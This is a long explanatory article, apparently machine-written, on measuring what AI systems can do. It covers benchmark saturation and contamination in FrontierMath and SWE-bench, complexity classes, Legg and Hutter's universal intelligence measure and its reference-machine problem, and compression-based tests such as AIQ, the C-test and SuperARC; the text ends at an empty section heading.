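# Mathematical and complexity-theoretic measures of what AI systems can do

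## Benchmarks, capability claims and the complexity theory needed to follow them

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Most public statements about what these systems can do rest on benchmark scores. Developers publish the scores when they release a model, and companies and regulators consult them when deciding how far to trust it. The scores have well-known faults, and since around 2000 some researchers have looked to mathematics for more rigorous measures. They draw largely on computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time, memory or circuitry is needed to solve a problem. Whether their proposals measure AI systems better than benchmarks do depends first on the strengths and weaknesses of benchmarks.

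### From a score to a claim about ability

FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model under test receives a problem, reasons in text, can run Python code, and submits a small Python function that returns the answer. It may use up to a million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), but once it reaches 660,000 it must answer in its next message. The score is the share of problems answered correctly, with no partial credit. Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of them public, and Epoch normally counts only the 41 private ones, so 40 correct answers give a score of 97.6%.

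Benchmark scores also depend on the harness, the software that manages a model's memory, tools and attempts during a test, and on elicitation, the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out a system's best performance. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch raised the token budget tenfold in November 2025 because models kept exceeding it. Epoch also marked three of Gemini 3 Pro's 48 answers wrong because the connection to the model kept failing. Chance affects scores too. GPT-5 Pro scored 13% on Tier 4 twice, solving six problems each time, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* notes that the two runs solved eight different problems between them.

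A score of 90% on an arithmetic test describes a system's performance on the sums in that test, perhaps a hundred of them, while the claim that the system "can do arithmetic" covers every possible sum. Three-digit numbers alone give 810,000 ordered pairs to add, and numbers can have any number of digits. The full set of tasks a claim covers is its task family, and a capability is what a system can do over the whole family, including tasks that nobody tested. A test samples part of the family. If testers draw the items at random, they can use statistics to calculate an error bound on the average score over the family. But benchmark builders mostly collect items they can find and grade automatically, and inferring a capability from the score then requires assuming that the rest of the family is like the sample.

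We can usually assume that a person who can do research mathematics can also compare two decimals. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the standard example of this assumption failing for language models, in which systems that solve research-level problems have also ranked 9.11 above 9.9.

### Saturation, leaked answers and faulty items

A benchmark saturates when it stops telling the best systems apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this for 60 text benchmarks. For each they took the gap between the best score and the fifth best, s₁ − s₅, and divided it by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone would produce. Their index is

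S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.

An index near 1 means the gap can't be distinguished from noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

The "nearly half" figure depends on one setting, however. To keep very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues computed the standard error as if a test of n items had only √n of them. Suppose a test has 2,500 items, the best system scores 92% and the fifth scores 90%. With 50 effective items, R is about 0.35 and the index is 0.88, which counts as high saturation. With all 2,500 items, R is about 2.5 and the index is 0.002, which counts as very low. When they switched to the full item count, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their order hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92). The ordering therefore depends little on this setting, but the count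 of 29 could only fall under the usual standard error. They also found no sign that keeping test items private slows saturation, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the most striking case. Professors and postdocs wrote most of its problems, each based on a few weeks of research, and Epoch once wrote that some might resist AI for decades. When the tier opened on 11 July 2025, the best score was about 5%, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 recounts in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It also solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

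The problems in FrontierMath Tier 4 changed as scores rose. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro raised the record on the original set from 19% to 31%, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a further rise to 38%. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page. The June version corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and dropped seven. On this new set, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2%. The rise from 38% to 83% therefore reflects both better models and a corrected problem set, since a system could solve a problem in the old set and still be marked wrong because of a faulty answer key.

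Epoch has already added a harder test alongside it. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, requires machine-checked proofs that settle 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra scored 3% on this test and 97.6% on the other, although both test research mathematics, so anyone making a claim about its "mathematical ability" has to specify which tasks the claim covers.

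SWE-bench Verified was for years a standard test of programming skill. Each item is a real bug report or request from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model sees the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write a change that passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI built the Verified version in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 items and keeping 500. It stopped using the benchmark in February 2026, as announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

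OpenAI had re-examined 138 items that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each item. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required details missing from the task description. For example, one imports a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Other tests checked for features outside the task. The 59.4% rate applies only to these hard items, but the 82 faulty ones make up 16% of the whole benchmark. An excellent programmer without inside knowledge would have struggled to score much above 84%, and the best published score was 80.9%.

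The models had inside knowledge of the benchmark. When OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models from different companies, all three reproduced fixes or wording from some items. Gemini 3 Flash output an item's text and solution when given only its identification number. Because the projects are public, their code and release notes end up in training data, and a model trained on the original fix can supply the names that an unfair test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI considered nearly impossible.

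OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, where scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too, and withdrew the recommendation after estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some faults lower scores, while others raise them because tests that check too little let incomplete solutions pass. Nobody can correct the total without checking the tasks one by one.

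Leakage is easier to rule out when a benchmark's maker withholds some problems from AI developers. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, while Epoch kept the other 20 to itself. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 and 55% of the 20. The samples are small, but training on the answers would produce the opposite difference.

### The case for flawed tests

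The field that relied on such tests has nevertheless advanced very quickly, and the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", thinks this needs explaining. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he lists the criticisms of benchmarks, from gaming and narrow goals to the exploited labour behind the datasets, and accepts them all. He then points to ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark that supported steady improvement for nearly a decade even though its users broke the rule that a test set stays locked away.

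There is more history on his side. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) credits ImageNet with setting off the deep learning boom in 2012, though it also recalls a speech-recognition benchmark of 1987 whose poor results helped to dry up AI funding. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) *The Benchmarking Epistemology*

 puts the first Nobel Prize for benchmark-driven research in 2024, when John Jumper was among the winners.

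Hardt's explanation is that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another, although scores do not. For *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset as large as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it, then trained the main model designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and each one's improvement over earlier designs was about as large as it had been there.

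That is good evidence for claims like "A is better than B". It is much weaker evidence for claims about a system's level of ability, such as "A can do arithmetic", and Hardt himself says that accuracy figures do not carry over even between similar datasets. Someone deciding whether a system is safe to release needs to know its level of ability.

Hardt also thinks that benchmarks may stop working as well as they have. Language models train on the web, so testers cannot know which of them have already trained on material that helps with a given test. Benchmarks now combine many tasks into one ranking, which brings in the paradoxes of voting, so adding a weak model to the list can change the order at the top. And as systems overtake human graders, testers use models as judges, which favour their own output. For the first problem, Hardt proposes fine-tuning every model (training it a little further)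 on the same task data just before the test, so that all of them are equally prepared. This requires permission to train the models, which outside testers of commercial systems often lack.

Akhtar and colleagues recommend refreshing benchmark items regularly, but that may not solve the problem either. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt's group proved that progress can stall after a few rounds when testers keep adding items that current models fail.

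### Cost, classes and circuits

Complexity theory studies how the computation required by a family of tasks grows with the length of the input. Adding two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n steps, and multiplying them takes about n². Going from 10 digits to 1,000 multiplies the number of steps by about 100 for addition and 10,000 for multiplication. Theorists write these growth rates as O(n) and O(n²), ignoring constant factors, which depend on the machine.

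A complexity class is a set of problems that can be solved within a given limit on how fast time, memory or circuit size grows with input length. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning within some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. One example is subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. If the list is 5, 11, 17, 23 and 31 and the total is 45, the answer 5 + 17 + 23 is quick to check, but finding it by brute force means trying up to 32 subsets. With 100 numbers, there are about 10³⁰ subsets. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for subset sum. The problem is NP-complete, so such an algorithm would yield one for every problem in NP.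 Every problem in P is also in NP. Most theorists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it.

A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that computes a function on inputs of fixed length, and its size is the number of gates. For example, (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b) is true exactly when the bits a and b differ, and computing it takes four gates. Chaining n − 1 copies of this circuit computes whether a string of n bits has an odd number of ones, using 4(n − 1) gates. Each circuit handles only one input length, so a problem with inputs of every length needs an infinite family of circuits, one per length. Circuits are a natural model of neural networks because one pass of a network over an input of fixed length is a fixed arrangement of arithmetic operations.

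The amount of computation an algorithm needs also depends on its input. Worst-case complexity is the most computation it needs for any input of a given length, and average-case complexity is the expected amount for inputs drawn from a stated distribution. Quicksort, for example, sorts a list by picking one element, splitting the rest into smaller and larger elements, and repeating on each part. If it always picks the first element, it takes about 11,000 comparisons on average to sort 1,000 items in random order, but 499,500 if the list is already sorted. Similarly, a benchmark score measures average-case accuracy over the distribution its items came from, so a system can score high and still fail every time on some inputs.

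### Kolmogorov complexity

Kolmogorov complexity measures a single object, not a family of objects, by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million repetitions of "01" has very low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. The length depends on the reference machine, which is the universal computer or programming language used to write the program. Switching machines changes the complexity by at most the same constant for every object, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two.

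No algorithm can compute this quantity for every string. If a 50,000-bit program could, a few more lines would make it go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The extended program would still be not much longer than 50,000 bits, yet it would print a string that no program under a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. Upper bounds can still be found, because any compressed file together with its decompressor is a program that prints the original, but there is no general way to confirm that no shorter program exists.

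### Infinite families and finite tests

A complexity class groups problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows as inputs grow without limit. A test has finitely many items, and any finite set of items is easy by this measure because a program can store the answers. No test result can therefore place a system inside or outside a complexity class. A problem's class also doesn't directly predict whether a system will solve particular instances of it. Subset sum is NP-complete, but with 20 numbers there are only about a million subsets, and a laptop can try them all in moments. Addition is among the easiest problems in P, but a language model can still fail at it when the numbers are long.

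The system under test is also finite. A trained model has a fixed number of weights and a limit on how much text it can take in at once, so without outside tools or memory it computes one finite function, which has no growth rate. The system can also change during use. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) points out that tests before release don't establish an upper limit on the abilities of a system that improves over repeated attempts by managing its context, although in Epoch's own board-game test of this, models have so far learned little or nothing from replaying.

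Researchers have several ways around the mismatch between asymptotic theory and finite models, and each has a drawback. They can prove theorems about a series of ever larger models, but this leaves open where any actual model falls. They can fix the input length and count gates, which gives concrete numbers, but good lower bounds on circuit size are very hard to prove. They can also lengthen the inputs step by step and measure how accuracy falls, but conclusions about longer inputs are still extrapolated from a finite test. Kolmogorov complexity avoids growth rates because it applies to single objects, but it is defined only up to a constant that depends on the reference machine, and for a short string that constant can be larger than the complexity itself.

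## Universal intelligence: one score over all computable environments

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) treats all environments that a computer can simulate as one task family, whereas benchmark builders work with task families that they can sample by hand. It weights each environment by its Kolmogorov complexity and defines an agent's intelligence as its total score over all of them. Legg and Hutter started from definitions of intelligence by psychologists and others, which they condensed into one sentence: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Each part of the formula corresponds to a part of that sentence.

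### The terms of the formula

In each turn, an environment sends an agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action from a fixed list. Formally, the agent π is a rule that gives the probability of each action, given everything that has happened so far. The environment μ is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given the same history. Legg and Hutter set no conditions on how an agent works inside, so a person pressing buttons or an enormous lookup table would count as an agent.

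In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins each round and the agent guesses whether zero, one or two heads will come up. If the guess is correct, the agent wins a prize. The guess is the action, the number of heads is the observation and the prize is the reward. The agent learns its goal only through the rewards, as a dog does when a trainer teaches it with treats.

The value V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter only admit environments where the total reward never exceeds 1. The coin game qualifies if a correct guess in round k earns 2^(−k), since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never adds up to more than 1. With fair coins, always guessing one head then has a value of 0.5, and always guessing two heads 0.25. The usual alternative is to shrink later rewards by a constant factor per step, but the score then depends on that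 factor, and Legg and Hutter wanted a definition without such a setting. At 0.95, for instance, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead, and some tasks need longer plans.

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave each one a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Every extra bit halves the weight. An agent's universal intelligence is then

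Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments that respect the limit on total reward. The weights add up to at most 1, so Υ lies between 0 and 1.

The weighting is a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its next value is 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct because it follows from the simpler rule. Legg and Hutter wanted agents that prefer simple explanations to do well on average, which requires giving simple environments more weight. The weight depends on an environment's complexity, which can differ from its difficulty. For example, a complex environment is very easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

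Legg and Hutter checked the formula against agents whose order seems obvious. An agent that acts at random scores low because it exploits no regularities. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can't do anything else. A simple learning program scores higher than both. It keeps a table of the reward that followed each action after each observation, picks the best action 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. It scores higher still with a longer memory, since it can then learn, for example, to alternate between two buttons. The highest possible score belongs to Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run. AIXI considers every environment consistent with its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter did not know where people would rank,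 but suggested that people might not score especially high because the human brain may be too specialised for the human senses.

### How the weights decide a ranking

Suppose there were only three environments, with the program lengths and rewards below. The weights are relative to that of C.

| Environment | Shortest program | Relative weight | Reward of agent 1 | Reward of agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
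| A | 10 bits | 1,024 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| B | 12 bits | 256 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C | 20 bits | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

Agent 1 scores 512 + 128 + 1 = 641. Agent 2 scores 614.4 + 51.2 + 0 = 665.6 and ranks higher, although it does worse in B and fails completely in C. Environment C hardly affects the ranking, because a lead of 0.001 in A adds more to the total than a perfect score in C.

Suppose we describe the same environments in another programming language, where A takes 12 bits and B takes 10, so the weights of A and B swap. Agent 1 still scores 641, but agent 2 falls to 153.6 + 204.8 = 358.4. The ranking has reversed, although neither agent's behaviour has changed.

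Switching the reference machine changes each program length by at most a constant, but Υ uses the length as an exponent. A constant of 100 bits can therefore change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Nearly all of the score comes from a limited set of environments with short programs, so changing a few weights can reverse a ranking.

### Rigging the reference machine

Hibbard's *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008) proved that the choice of reference machine can give a single environment nearly all the weight. For any environment and any positive integer n, Hibbard builds a new machine from an ordinary one. The one-bit program "1" runs the chosen environment. Programs that start with between 1 and n zeros, followed by a 1, never finish. A program that starts with n + 1 zeros runs whatever follows on the ordinary machine. The new machine is still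 universal, since it can run everything the ordinary one can, only with longer programs. But the chosen environment has weight 1/2, and all the others together have weight below 2^(−n).

With n = 10, all the other environments together contribute less than 0.001 to the score. If the chosen environment is chess, an agent's universal intelligence is almost exactly half its chess score, and Deep Blue moves from near the bottom of the ranking to near the top.

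Leike and Hutter (2015) took the argument further in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. AIXI also depends on a reference machine, which sets its prior probability for each environment. They took an arbitrary computable rule of behaviour, such as doing nothing, and built an environment that behaves like the usual mixture of all environments while the agent follows the rule, but gives no reward ever again once the agent breaks it. They then built a reference machine that puts nearly all the weight on this environment. An agent that maximises expected reward on this machine follows the rule unless it already expects almost no future reward from doing so, because breaking the rule would almost certainly lose it all future reward. Since it never breaks the rule, it never gets the evidence that would correct this belief.

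So "do nothing" can score as close as we like to the maximum, given a suitable machine. Conversely, an AIXI built on a rigged machine can score as close as we like to the minimum on an ordinary one. Leike and Hutter also kept AIXI fixed and rigged the measure instead. They took the first action AIXI would choose and built an environment where that action earns a reward of 0 forever and any other earns a reward of 1 forever. If that environment has a weight of 0.99, AIXI scores at most 0.01 and every agent with a different first action scores at least 0.99.

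In 2007 Legg and Hutter listed objectivity among the properties of their measure, but admitted that changing the universal machine could change the order of agents. Leike and Hutter later concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". They proved that for any computable agent there is a universal machine under which it scores near the top, so requiring the machine to be universal is not enough to fix the ranking. Their proofs don't show that two sensible machines would give very different rankings, and they call the machines in those proofs unnatural.

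### Which machines are natural?

Legg and Hutter had suggested limiting the size of the reference machine, measured by its number of states and symbols. They expected that switching from one small machine to another would change the scores of highly capable agents very little. Hibbard recommended an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic, because numbers describe much of the physical world and environments written in such a language would resemble that world. He also wanted a minimum and a maximum program length, with the minimum preventing a handful of tiny programs from determining the whole score.

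Nobody had defined "natural" precisely by 2015. Markus Müller tried to rank universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, but Leike and Hutter note that this failed because the calculation has no stable solution. Another idea is to require that short programs translate between the chosen machine and a standard one. As Leike and Hutter point out, the same question then arises about the standard machine. The requirement also may not exclude the rigged machines. By their bounds, the machine that enforces a rule needs about 7 extra bits to run ordinary programs (when the margin of error is 0.01), and the translator in the other direction is short if the rule is simple.

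Avoiding the choice by weighting all environments equally is worse. Hibbard considered environments with a finite number of states that never return to the same state, and gave equal weight to all those with the same number of states. He proved that every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. Under that weighting, an environment's past behaviour carries no information about its future, so agents have nothing to learn. A useful measure must therefore favour some kinds of regularity over others.

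The measure may not need to favour simplicity this strongly, though. Occam's razor is a rule for choosing between answers, and Hibbard objected that the programs in Υ are questions. Longer programs tend to be harder questions, so arguably they should count for more. The weights must eventually shrink towards zero if there are infinitely many environments, but a measure over a large finite set could give the harder ones more weight.

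In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) described how the choice of reference machine affects which environments count most. If the machine resembles Lisp, a programming language built around lists, then environments that involve lists have short programs and count for more. If it resembles Prolog, a language built around logical rules, environments with a logical structure count for more. A more elaborate machine could include three-dimensional space and elementary physics, so that the likely tasks resemble those of the real world. They also argued that very powerful agents would score well on any machine if they could first train on sample environments, and that the choice matters mainly for more limited agents, which are the only ones anyone can test.

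So whoever picks the machine decides which tasks matter, as a benchmark builder does by picking items. The score still has an advantage over a benchmark, because the choice is explicit and covers an unlimited supply of tasks that nobody selected individually. But how meaningful the score is depends on the reasons for choosing that machine.

### Replacing K with something computable

The other obstacle is that no algorithm computes K, so nobody can work out the exact weights even after choosing a machine. Legg and Hutter replied that a definition need not be a test, and compared intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities. No one can check for every regularity, so in practice people run a set of statistical tests. But if mathematicians defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passes them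 all. Legg and Hutter likewise preferred to keep an ideal definition of intelligence and look for better approximations to it.

One approximation is a complexity measure by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, known as Kt. It adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of length(p) + log₂ time(p), over all programs p that print x.

A 20-bit program that takes 1,024 steps scores 20 + 10 = 30. A 25-bit program that prints the same output in 8 steps scores 25 + 3 = 28, so under Kt the longer but faster program is the simpler description.

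Unlike K, Kt is computable. We can check whether an object has a Kt of at most 30 by running every program of length l ≤ 30 for 2^(30−l) steps and seeing whether any of them prints the object. Programs that take longer can't qualify, so the search always ends, but the work roughly doubles with each bit added to the bound. Switching reference machines still changes Kt by at most a constant, provided that the machines can simulate each other with at most a constant-factor slowdown.

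José Hernández-Orallo used Kt to build a test, the C-test, which he first published with a colleague in 1998. The items look like those in an IQ test. The sequence a, d, g, j, which continues with m, has a complexity of 9, while a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12. The second sequence alternates between two patterns, one going backwards through the alphabet (a, z, y, x) and one going forwards two letters at a time (a, c, e), so the answer is g. The pattern's complexity sets the item's difficulty, whereas the makers of ordinary IQ tests have no formal measure of difficulty.

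Every item in the C-test has one explanation that is much simpler than any other, so it has a single correct answer. This also makes the choice of reference machine matter less, because switching machines changes the answer only if it changes the program lengths by more than the gap between the simplest explanation and the next. Legg and Hutter report that the test gave intuitively reasonable results with people. As far as they knew in 2007, no other formal definition of intelligence had produced a usable test.

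They also criticised the C-test for being passive. The test-taker predicts a sequence but can't influence it, so the test doesn't measure exploration, meaning trying things out to learn what they do. The test also requires a lot of computation. Legg and Veness note that it had to execute over two trillion programs to compute the complexity of a single 15-symbol program.

The method also has a weakness, because a machine with no other ability can answer every item by running the search that measures the item's complexity. That search finds the simplest program for the sequence, and the program also gives the next letter. Legg and Hutter had the same worry about giving human IQ tests to computers, since a collection of special-purpose algorithms might earn a respectable score and be useless at everything else.

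### Sampling random programs

Legg and Veness found a way to estimate Υ without computing any complexities. If we write a program by tossing a coin for each bit, a particular program of length l comes up with probability 2^(−l). Short programs then appear more often in just the right proportion, and a plain average over N random programs estimates a weighted sum:

Υ̂(π) = (1/N) × Σ V̂(π, pᵢ),

where V̂(π, pᵢ) is the reward that the agent collects in one trial with program pᵢ. The result differs slightly from the original definition, because all the programs that produce an environment contribute to its weight, and not only the shortest. They named the estimate the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ.

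Their reference machine was BF, a tiny programming language with eight instructions that move along a tape, change the symbol in the current cell, read, write and loop. They added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments could involve chance. In each cycle the program reads the agent's recent actions. The first symbol it writes becomes the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100, and the next is the observation. Some programs never stop, so Legg and Veness discarded any that used more than 1,000 steps in a cycle. About 90% stayed within the limit. One random bit per program determines whether all its rewards change sign, so a random agent's average score is exactly zero.

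They tested six agents:

- Random picks its actions at random.
- Freq tracks the average reward of each action and ignores its observations.
- Q(0) is a simple form of Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward for each action in each situation.
- Q(λ) also uses each reward to update its estimates for earlier steps.
- HLQ(λ) works like Q(λ) but sets its own learning rate.
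- MC-AIXI approximates AIXI by learning a model of the environment and simulating possible futures with it.

The main test used tapes with five symbols and 10,000 sampled programs for every agent except MC-AIXI, which was slow to run. With 100,000 cycles per program, the agents ranked in the order listed, from Random at zero to MC-AIXI at the top, as Legg and Veness had expected. With fewer cycles, all the scores fell. MC-AIXI lost the top place because it was slow to learn, while the other agents stayed in the same order. More simulations per step consistently raised MC-AIXI's score, but a longer memory seemed to stop helping at a depth of about eight.

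Legg and Veness then varied the machine by using 2, 10 and 20 symbols, enlarging the observations, swapping the positions of reward and observation on the tape, and raising the computation limit. The results were qualitatively the same each time. This is encouraging, but all the variants were versions of BF, and nobody had disputed that very similar machines give similar rankings. A fair test of the objection would compare BF with a machine built on different principles, such as the Lisp-like and Prolog-like machines they had described. They acknowledged providing only one data point.

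The sampled environments were also small. Almost 40% of the eligible programs had 10 symbols or fewer. Legg and Veness found programs with fewer than five symbols uninteresting, and many of those with around 30 incomprehensible. A high AIQ is therefore evidence that an agent learns small abstract patterns quickly, but it doesn't by itself show that the agent would do well on practical tasks. The experiment showed that the definition can yield a working test with an open-ended supply of new items, which no developer could leak in advance. Developers could still train an agent on other samples from the same machine, and Legg and Veness tuned their agents' settings for the best scores.

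### People and a simple learning program

Since the definition applies to any agent, a test based on it should work for people too. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) proposed tests of this kind for any subject, including machines, animals and even extraterrestrials. For *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, a master's thesis supervised by Hernández-Orallo, Insa Cabrera (2011) gave the same exercises from prototype tests to people and to a Q-learning program, to see whether the difference in their scores matched the expected difference in intelligence.

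Legg and Veness describe the exercises as taking place in small worlds of 3, 6 or 9 states with random connections between them. A reward or punishment moved through the states along a fixed random path, and the agent had to learn where to go. The experimenters estimated the complexity of each world by compressing its description with gzip, a common file compressor. People did no better than the Q-learning program, which consisted of little more than a table of numbers.

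A measure that gives a person the same score as a small table of numbers is of little use for judging which jobs a machine could take over from people. A defender of the measure could still accept this result, because Legg and Hutter had already suggested that people might not score especially high.

Legg and Veness instead suspected a problem with the exercises. Worlds with simple random patterns suit algorithms and give people little chance to use what they know about objects, causes or other people. The worlds also weren't generated by a universal machine, so they were not a random sample of the environments in Υ. If the exercises were at fault, the result is evidence against the prototype but not against the definition.

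Both experiments relied on intuition to judge the test. Legg and Veness counted it as a success that their agents ranked in the expected order, and they looked for a fault in the exercises when people and Q-learning did not. They conceded that no experiment can confirm that a test of intelligence is correct. IQ tests, however, are supported by the fact that their scores predict school results, which are not part of the test. Legg and Veness did not check whether an agent's AIQ predicts its performance on any task outside their sample of BF programs.

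## SuperARC: scoring language models by compression

Legg and Veness ran simple learning agents on random programs. *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2026) applied the same theory to commercial language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each model received short sequences of digits and had to give a formula or program that reproduces them. A model scores well if it finds a compact rule that generates the sequence, and almost nothing if it repeats the digits.

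SuperARC is based on the premise that to understand something is to compress it. Newton's laws replaced long records of planetary positions with a few equations. General relativity later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's laws could fit only with added corrections. Hector Zenil, who conceived the test, told Nautilus in *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) that compression is "basically the history of science". A compact rule also makes prediction possible, because anyone can apply it beyond the existing data.

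Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues limit the claim to abstraction and prediction. They accept that a system could do very well on SuperARC and still have no common sense or social intelligence.

### Counting what small programs print

Scoring a model this way requires an estimate of Kolmogorov complexity. Ordinary file compressors mainly detect repetition, and they are useless on strings of a dozen bits. For short strings, Zenil and various co-authors developed the Coding Theorem Method (CTM). It relies on a theorem that links a string's complexity to how often random programs print it:

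K(s) = −log₂ m(s) + a constant,

where m(s) is the probability that a random program prints s. Simple strings have short programs, and random sampling hits short programs more often.

Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012) estimated these probabilities by brute force in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*. A Turing machine is a minimal computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, following a fixed table of rules. With five internal states and two symbols, there are about 26.6 trillion such machines. Symmetries cut the number that had to be run to about 9.7 trillion, which took 25 processors 18 days. Each machine started on a blank tape, and the researchers recorded what it had written when it stopped. They gave up on any machine still running after 500 steps, which lost very little because only 50 machines in a sample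 of 12.3 billion stopped between step 500 and step 5,000.

The result is a table of 99,608 strings, including every string of up to 11 bits and all but two of the 12-bit strings. About one in 306 of the machines that stopped produced 1011, so its estimated complexity is log₂ 306, or 8.26 bits. For 10111011, which repeats 1011, the share is about one in 2.15 million, or 21.04 bits. The string 10111101, which is 1011 followed by its mirror image, is slightly more common, at 20.84 bits.

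All three estimates are larger than the strings themselves, so they can't be read as the length of a compressed version. Only the order of the strings means much. The order depends on the type of machine, as with every measure of this kind, but it changed little when Soler-Toscano and colleagues moved from four-state machines to five-state ones (a rank correlation of 0.93 over 1,832 strings).

CTM can detect structure that other methods miss. The string 001010110101 looks random, and because it has six zeros and six ones, measures based on symbol counts rate it as close to maximally complex. But Zenil, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy*, found that many small machines print it, so CTM rates it as simple.

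### Longer strings

The cost of CTM grows so fast that its full tables stop at about 12 bits. For anything longer, Zenil and colleagues cut the string into blocks, look up each distinct block in the table, and add a small charge for repeats. This is the Block Decomposition Method (BDM):

BDM(s) = Σ [CTM(xᵢ) + log₂ nᵢ],

where xᵢ is a distinct block and nᵢ is the number of times it occurs.

BDM can reverse CTM's ranking of two strings, as it does when the two 8-bit strings above are cut into 4-bit blocks. The string 10111011 is 1011 twice, so its BDM is 8.26 + log₂ 2 = 9.26 bits. The string 10111101 consists of 1011 and 1101, which have the same CTM value because one is the other reversed, so its BDM is 8.26 + 8.26 = 16.52 bits, even though CTM rated the whole string as the simpler of the two. Nobody would use BDM on strings this short, but the same reversal can happen with longer strings,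 where there is rarely a direct CTM value to compare with.

BDM also ignores the order of the blocks, so shuffling them leaves the estimate unchanged. Overlapping the blocks reduces this problem but inflates the estimate. In an example by Zenil and colleagues, the estimate for a string of 18 alternating zeros and ones is 57.57 bits.

On long data, BDM loses most of its advantage over block entropy. *Tighter Bounds for Algorithmic Complexity Estimation* (2026) notes that, with a fixed block size and table, the difference between the two becomes negligible relative to the number of blocks. Block entropy depends only on how often each distinct block occurs. BDM can therefore detect rules inside a block, but little more than repetition across blocks.

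### The three exploratory tasks

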